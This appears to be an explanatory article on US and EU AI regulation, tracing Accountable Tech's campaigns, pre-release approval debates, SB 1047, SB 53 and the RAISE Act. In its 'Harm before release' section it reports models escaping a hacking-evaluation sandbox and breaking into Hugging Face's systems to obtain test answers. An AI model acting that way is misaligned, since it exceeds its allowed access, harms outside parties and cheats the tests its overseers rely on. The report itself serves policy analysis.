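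In practice the government still influenced releases, and OpenAI delayed the rollout of one model after a reported White House request. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that nobody knew what had made the models under review too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. In August, five Democratic senators complained of "opaque standards" (Senator Gillibrand's office, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The Zero Trust framework would at least make companies publish their evidence, but without a stated threshold, its regulator could be just as unpredictable.

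Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that, in September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws.

### Would approval protect the largest companies?

No critic appears to have directly challenged the framework's version of approval, and the published objections are to approval before release in general. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Adam Thierer framed the choice as between a precautionary and a "proactionary" legal default. A precautionary default requires developers to show that a technology is safe before they may use it, while a proactionary one lets them go ahead unless someone shows a good reason to stop them. Thierer favours the proactionary default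 and, with Neil Chilson, called proposals such as pre-market approval "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation".

The legal scholar Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written in the first alarm over a new technology tend to "entrench incumbents". Requiring approval can have this effect because the costs take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If testing and paperwork cost $2 million, that is a fifth of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million a year, but a negligible share of Google's. The three groups had made the same complaint about regimes built on audits, yet their third principle includes annual assessments with outside audits. They would match a company's duties to its role in the supply chain, which would help start-ups that build on other companies' models, but they offered no exemption or financial help for small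 developers.

AI Now conceded part of the point in 2024, writing that the FDA's hurdles hinder competition between drug companies. It also worried about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. By one 2022 estimate, fees from companies pay for 65% of the FDA's work. An AI regulator would probably need to run its tests on cloud computers rented from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose AI products it would be judging.

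According to Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew on the FDA's methods in considering how to oversee large general-purpose models. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) supported government oversight but warned against relying on a single laboratory test of "frontier" models. The research group wanted checks throughout development and use, which is closer to what the framework proposes.

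The best argument for requiring approval is that it gives companies a reason to study their products. The law professor Amy Kapczynski, who advised AI Now on its report, has pointed out that people understood little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI developers similarly lack an incentive to investigate their products' faults and publish the results. This argument holds even if the regulator rarely refuses anyone. It also suggests a compromise, in which the law requires approval for uses such as hiring, where regulators can say what a good result looks like. General-purpose models would need documentation and testing, but not a verdict of "not harmful". AI Now didn't go quite that far. Asked whether AI needs an FDA, many of the experts it had convened answered, "No, at least not in that exact form."

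### The European version

The European Union's AI Act already makes many of these duties law for systems it classes as high-risk, including software that analyses CVs. The duties cover risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the screening tool, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

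The Act differs from the framework on who judges the evidence. Under the Act, the developer of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance, registers the product in an EU database and puts it on sale without a regulator's prior approval. The three groups had warned against this kind of internal audit. Unlike the framework, however, the Act is law, with set dates and penalties.

Lawmakers postponed the EU's deadlines for high-risk AI systems partly because the technical standards were not ready, as Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains. The EU had passed a law requiring companies to show that their systems were safe enough before it had finished working out how they could do so. An American law based on the framework would probably need a similar delay. Europe has moved faster on generative AI, where a duty to put machine-readable labels on AI-generated content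 took effect on 2 December 2026.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking skills. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented and disclosed that one of the models was a research prototype "never intended for public release". According to Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions it had missed, and Meta made a similar disclosure.

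Checks tied to release would not have covered that prototype. Kwon and Casper (2026) had warned in January that some AI rules cover only systems that companies offer to outsiders. After the incident, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined the new state laws and found that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. The position in Europe is also uncertain. OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office, but the AI Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that a company's internal use of a model can count as putting it into service. Even on that reading, testing before such use would remain exempt.

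The Zero Trust framework is ambiguous about internal testing. Its third principle applies "at each phase of the AI system lifecycle", which would include such testing. But approval comes just before release, and the duty to report serious risks comes afterward. The groups described an earlier check in drug law but did not carry it over to AI. A drug company needs the FDA's permission before its first trial on people, because a trial can injure someone even if the drug never goes on sale. The equivalent for AI would be a regulator inspecting the containment before a company ran a dangerous test.

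Some newer proposals would regulate work inside the laboratory. One would make companies evaluate an internal model before using it to develop its successor. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is generally sceptical of new regulation but finds this more practical than a ban on self-improving AI. Lorica also asks who would set the criteria and who would decide. The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill backed by Senator Bernie Sanders, would require permits from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence for work on "advanced" AI. The department's secretary would define "advanced" and could change the definition as the technology develops, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

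## What did Gill and Lehrich argue about AI regulation, and what did their campaigns achieve?

Gill and Lehrich saw AI as a repeat of social media, which Congress had left almost unregulated for more than a decade. In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, Lehrich told NBC News that the AI race showed "how far behind Congress is" on technology. In May, Lehrich, by then a senior adviser to Accountable Tech, told the news site The Messenger that Congress's slowness "undermines our ability" to deal with generative AI.

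### Sam Altman and the lesson of Facebook

On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that government intervention would be "critical" to reduce the risks of powerful AI, as O'Brien (2023) reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*. He suggested an agency to license the most powerful systems. The same day, *Fast Company* published an essay in which Gill asked whether Altman was "the new Mark Zuckerberg". In the passage reproduced in Accountable Tech's *POV* (2023), Gill mocked the idea of a "bipartisan steak dinner" in Altman's honour and told Congress to scrutinise the technology instead. *Forbes* quoted another passage, in which Gill said lawmakers seemed ready to let Altman self-regulate "under the guise of 'innovation'".

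The dinner was real, and members of Congress had attended it the night before the hearing. In AI Now Institute's *Congress is racing to regulate AI*, Sarah Myers West also attributed the hearing's friendly tone to such private events.

Gill's comparison implied that Altman would welcome regulation only until it became inconvenient. Within ten days, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. Marcus writes in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* that OpenAI was also lobbying to weaken that law while supporting regulation in Washington. Fortune (2025) reported that by May 2025 Altman was asking senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

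More recent events fit the comparison less well. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic backed a petition from 1,224 AI workers for regulation to "pace the frontier", and Zuckerberg publicly disagreed, according to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development*. The essay did little to change Altman's reception at the time, and four months after it appeared he was back in the Senate as an invited guest.

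### Broken promises and closed doors

Gill responded to the voluntary commitments of July 2023 in Accountable Tech's *Statement on Big Tech Companies’ Commitment to Voluntary AI Safeguards* (2023). Gill applauded the Biden administration and called the safeguards "important first steps", but said they could not replace legislation. Gill also called for the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to confirm that deceptive AI advertisements broke its ban on fraudulent misrepresentation, and for the FTC to use its planned rules on commercial surveillance to limit harm from AI.

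In September 2024 the FEC declined to write a new rule but said the existing ban applied whatever technology a campaign used. This met part of Gill's first request, although another group, Public Citizen, had filed the formal petition. The FTC never finished its surveillance rules.

Accountable Tech's tone hardened in September 2023, when Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer invited technology executives to the first of a series of private "AI Insight Forums". The day before the forum, the group bought digital advertisements aimed at Capitol Hill and published its *Broken Promises Report* (2023), a short memo on pledges that Google, Meta and OpenAI had failed to keep. The Guardian's coverage of that week's hearings quoted the group's communications director, Bianca Recto, who said tech companies' self-regulation "looks a lot like their own self-interest".

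The memo's best example concerned OpenAI, which in March 2023 had banned political campaigns from using ChatGPT to write messages for particular groups of voters. The Washington Post found months later that ChatGPT would still write them. OpenAI's rule was specific enough for anyone to check, but other examples were less clear-cut. YouTube had promised in 2019 to stop showing personalised advertisements on children's videos. The memo said Google directly contradicted this promise by calling advertisements for adults on such videos "useful", but an advertisement aimed at parents breaks the promise only if Google used personal data to target it. Apart from the tests of Google's location data, the memo relied mostly on other people's reporting.

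The forum went ahead in private. Bill Gates, Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman were among those invited, according to Confino (2023). Schumer defended it by saying that senators had to learn about AI before they could write laws for it. Fortune (2023) quoted Schumer as calling AI regulation "one of the most difficult issues we can ever take on", because the technology was complicated, kept changing and affected the whole world. Lehrich had argued the opposite a month earlier, when the framework came out, saying in Accountable Tech's press release that Congress should act quickly "precisely because" these opaque systems could have such large effects.

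Schumer and three other senators published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 as a 31-page "roadmap". In Accountable Tech's *Statement on Senator Schumer’s AI Roadmap* (2024), Gill called the forums "a dream scenario for the tech industry" and said the senators were concrete about the industry's priorities while "merely hand-waving" at inequality, elections and energy use. The roadmap did cover discrimination and call for a privacy law and transparency rules, as Mintz's *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* (2024) set out. But its most definite proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence, and a software trade association quickly praised the roadmap, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024).

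Schumer called the roadmap "balanced". In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks on the Release of the Roadmap*, he said committees were now getting involved, "which is what we want", and pointed to three bipartisan bills on AI in elections that a committee was considering that day.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which later worked with Accountable Tech against the AI moratorium, did not share Gill's view and called the roadmap an important step forward (Gastfriend (2024), in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Applauds Release of Senate AI Roadmap*). Accountable Tech instead contributed to a "shadow report" that EPIC and 52 other organisations and advocates released five days later. According to EPIC (2024), the report drew on a decade of research into AI harms to argue that policy had already moved well past Schumer's starting point.

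Congress didn't pass any of the three election bills or a general AI law, and it didn't provide the $32 billion a year, so the industry mainly gained time from the process. Gill had complained about this, but the group's campaign hadn't shortened the delay.

### An executive order that lasted fifteen months

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, came closer to what the group wanted. In Accountable Tech's *Statement on President Biden’s Executive Order on AI* (2023), Gill praised its "premarket testing requirements". The order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. But no agency could use those results to stop a release, and the order contained none of the framework's outright bans. Technology groups also "lined up to praise" it, according to Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order, sparking agency work*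 (2023), which suggests that it required little of them that they had not already accepted.

Gill had warned that executive action "can only go so far", and Donald Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025. Gill then said in Accountable Tech's *Statement on President Trump’s Repeal of White House Order on AI* (2025) that protections against AI fraud and against discrimination in housing would "disappear". This overstated the loss, because fraud remained illegal and housing law still applied to decisions made by software, as the three groups had argued in their framework. The duty to report safety tests did disappear, because Congress had never put it into a statute.

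### Election deepfakes

Much of the group's AI work in 2024 concerned deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. In June it signed a letter, organised by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, about voting disinformation. In August it led a letter from 40 organisations to Meta, Snap, TikTok, YouTube and X. The signatories wanted the platforms to detect and prohibit deceptive deepfakes of candidates and election officials before the presidential election, label all political content made with AI, and let researchers see how they enforced their rules (Accountable Tech's *40 Civil Society Orgs Demand Big Tech Take Action to Prevent Deepfakes* (2024)).

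The letter gave two American examples, a robocall that imitated Biden's voice to deceive voters in New Hampshire and a video with a fake Kamala Harris voice-over that Musk had shared on X. The video's maker had labelled it a parody, but Musk's post left the label out. The signatories' proposed rule exempted satire that viewers could easily recognise, so a moderator might have had to allow the original post and remove Musk's.

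The maker of the Harris video also sued over a new California law against election deepfakes. A federal judge paused most of the law in October 2024, and Gill issued a statement on the ruling. The judge struck the law down in 2025 on First Amendment grounds. No platform appears to have said that it changed its rules because of the letter.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was the group's best chance of writing into law its demand that developers prove their models safe before release. California state senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, test each model before release, be able to shut it down and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as an attack that caused mass casualties or at least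 $500 million in damage.

Accountable Tech asked Californians to call their representatives before the legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and then turned to Governor Gavin Newsom. According to its *Statement on Gov. Newsom’s Veto of California’s Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024), it collected over 7,300 signatures and directed more than 550 emails and nearly 100 calls to the governor's office. Supporters made over 4,000 calls in September, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist*, so the group accounted for roughly one call in 40. Its petition was also global, and Newsom had little reason to worry about signers who couldn't vote in California.

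Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, and Gill called the decision "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies". In his veto message, quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe but said the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. He also objected that it singled out models by size when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The law firm Covington & Burling noted that he wanted legislation to consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

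Meta, OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, as did the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li. Business groups said it would stifle innovation and make California lose its lead (CalChamber's *Statement on Governor’s Veto of SB 1047* (2024)). Newsom had also worried about a "chilling effect" on open-source AI. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't control what people do with their copies, and might stop publishing models if it could be liable for the results.

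Opposing the bill was awkward for the companies, since all three had promised safety testing in the voluntary commitments. The head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, said the bill "simply aimed to hold" companies to those promises (Aguirre (2024), in *Veto of SB 1047*). A company could honestly support testing and still object to lawsuits over how well it had tested. But the episode was better evidence about voluntary promises than most of what the group had offered in its September 2023 memo. The industry was also divided. Anthropic judged the bill good on balance, and Musk supported it even though it would have covered his company xAI.

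### Was this the distraction the framework had warned about?

The three groups' framework had described talk of human extinction and calls for a new agency as industry delaying tactics. A year later Accountable Tech was campaigning for SB 1047, a bill about mass-casualty attacks. Its policy director, Kaili Lambe, told The Hill that the bill dealt with "some of the biggest and scariest unknown potential uses of AI". In a statement on the veto, Gill tried to combine concerns about present and future harm, saying that AI was already threatening democracy, civil rights and the environment and might also cause "other catastrophic harms". The bill would have done little about the current threats Gill listed.

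The group could have replied that it objected to companies invoking extinction to delay regulation. SB 1047 was a regulation that companies were fighting, and its tests and outside audits were close to the framework's requirements.

That reply doesn't address the bill's threshold, the kind of limit Myers West had criticised OpenAI for seeking. Few if any models on the market in 2024 would have met it. In this respect, Newsom's preference for judging a system by its use was closer to the framework than the bill was. The group seems to have backed SB 1047 because it was the strongest AI bill with a real chance of becoming law, which is a reasonable way to choose but a change from its 2023 priorities.

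On 27 July 2023, two weeks before the framework appeared, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed a commission to regulate the largest technology platforms. Gill told The Verge that it would "complement the work of our existing regulatory bodies". The commission would mainly have dealt with competition and privacy on platforms that already dominated their markets, whereas Altman wanted an agency to license future AI models, so Gill could support the commission while distrusting Altman's proposal. Still, Accountable Tech's position would have been unclear to readers in August, when EPIC said that the groups weren't endorsing a new regulator even though Gill had just endorsed one.

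### The AI moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing the AI moratorium, which would have blocked state and local AI regulation for ten years. Accountable Tech, ARI and Public Citizen organised a petition against the moratorium, and Axios' *Nonprofits launch petition against AI moratorium* (2025) reported more than 25,000 signatures by 4 June. By 17 June the petition had more than 60,000 signatures, and its organisers included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media (Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025)).

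On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, although the result was less certain than the margin suggests. Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, had agreed a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn that would have cut it to five years and added exemptions. Blackburn abandoned the deal, saying the text could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Tech Policy Press' *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). After the deal collapsed, even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium, as PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported.

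Blackburn's change of mind was therefore decisive, and many people had been trying to bring it about. Forty state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers opposed the moratorium, according to Public Citizen's *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed it. Demand Progress, another advocacy group, led a coalition of more than 140 organisations and said its campaigns had prompted over 100,000 people to contact Congress. Blackburn also had a local reason, because her home state of Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

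Gill claimed only a share of the credit, for joining "dozens of organizations" that sent senators thousands of calls and messages (Accountable Tech's *Statement on Senate’s Rejection of AI Moratorium* (2025)). That is fair, because the petition added to pressure that probably mattered, but nobody can show that the vote would have gone differently without it.

### The RAISE Act and SB 53

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it applied to developers of models that cost over $100 million to train, and it defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. ASIS International pointed out that, unlike SB 1047, it did not require a way to shut models down. Gill urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill and predicted a "seismic shift in the fight for AI safeguards" (Accountable Tech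 (2025)).

The industry raised much the same objections as it had in California. The trade association CCIA (2025) said the bill would make developers responsible for how other people used their tools, and NetChoice, another trade association, said it would compel speech and add to a patchwork of state laws.

In September 2025, six weeks after Accountable Tech announced its closure, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower California bill by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic endorsed the bill and described its approach as "trust but verify", which places more trust in companies than the Zero Trust framework does. Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December on condition that the legislature rewrite it to follow California's law more closely.

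| Law | Main duty before release | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Test the model, and hold it back if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat |
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety plan and a summary of risk assessments | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million |
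| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Write a safety plan, and hold the model back if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 72 hours | $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat |
| RAISE Act as amended (due in force January 2027) | Publish a safety plan and a transparency report | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

The amendments removed the duty to hold back a dangerous model, the part of the New York bill closest to the framework. Tech:NYC, an industry association, welcomed the alignment with California in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025). The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group, also celebrated, crediting parents and the bill's two sponsors. Accountable Tech had publicly supported the bill, along with youth activists, but there is no sign that it shaped the text. Both states now require companies to publish their plans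 for addressing catastrophic risks, without requiring them to prove that a model is safe enough to release.

### Federal pre-emption since the vote

Gill warned after the Senate vote that the fight was "far from over". In November 2025 President Trump backed a new ban on state AI laws. More than 250 organisations opposed it, and Congress left it out of the annual defence bill. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband grants. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so state laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them. The department's case against Colorado is one test of this legal strategy.

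In June 2026 OpenAI was trying another route, encouraging important states to pass matching laws that would work as a national standard and fill the "federal vacuum", according to Semafor's *Sam Altman goes to the Hill as OpenAI preps policy framework*. Accountable Tech had handed its efforts to Design It For Us, which continued at least this part of the AI work by supporting a petition from some 3,800 Massachusetts voters asking Representative Lori Trahan not to co-sponsor a ban on state AI laws (MacKenzie, in *Voters Warn Trahan*).

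Approval before release has also gained supporters whom Accountable Tech never sought. In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies asked the president for mandatory testing and "government approval of potentially dangerous frontier AI systems" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). September's draft Senate bill includes federal powers like those Accountable Tech had campaigned for, but it would also override state AI laws, which the group had campaigned against. Anyone who shares the group's aims would have to decide whether gaining those powers justifies overriding state laws.
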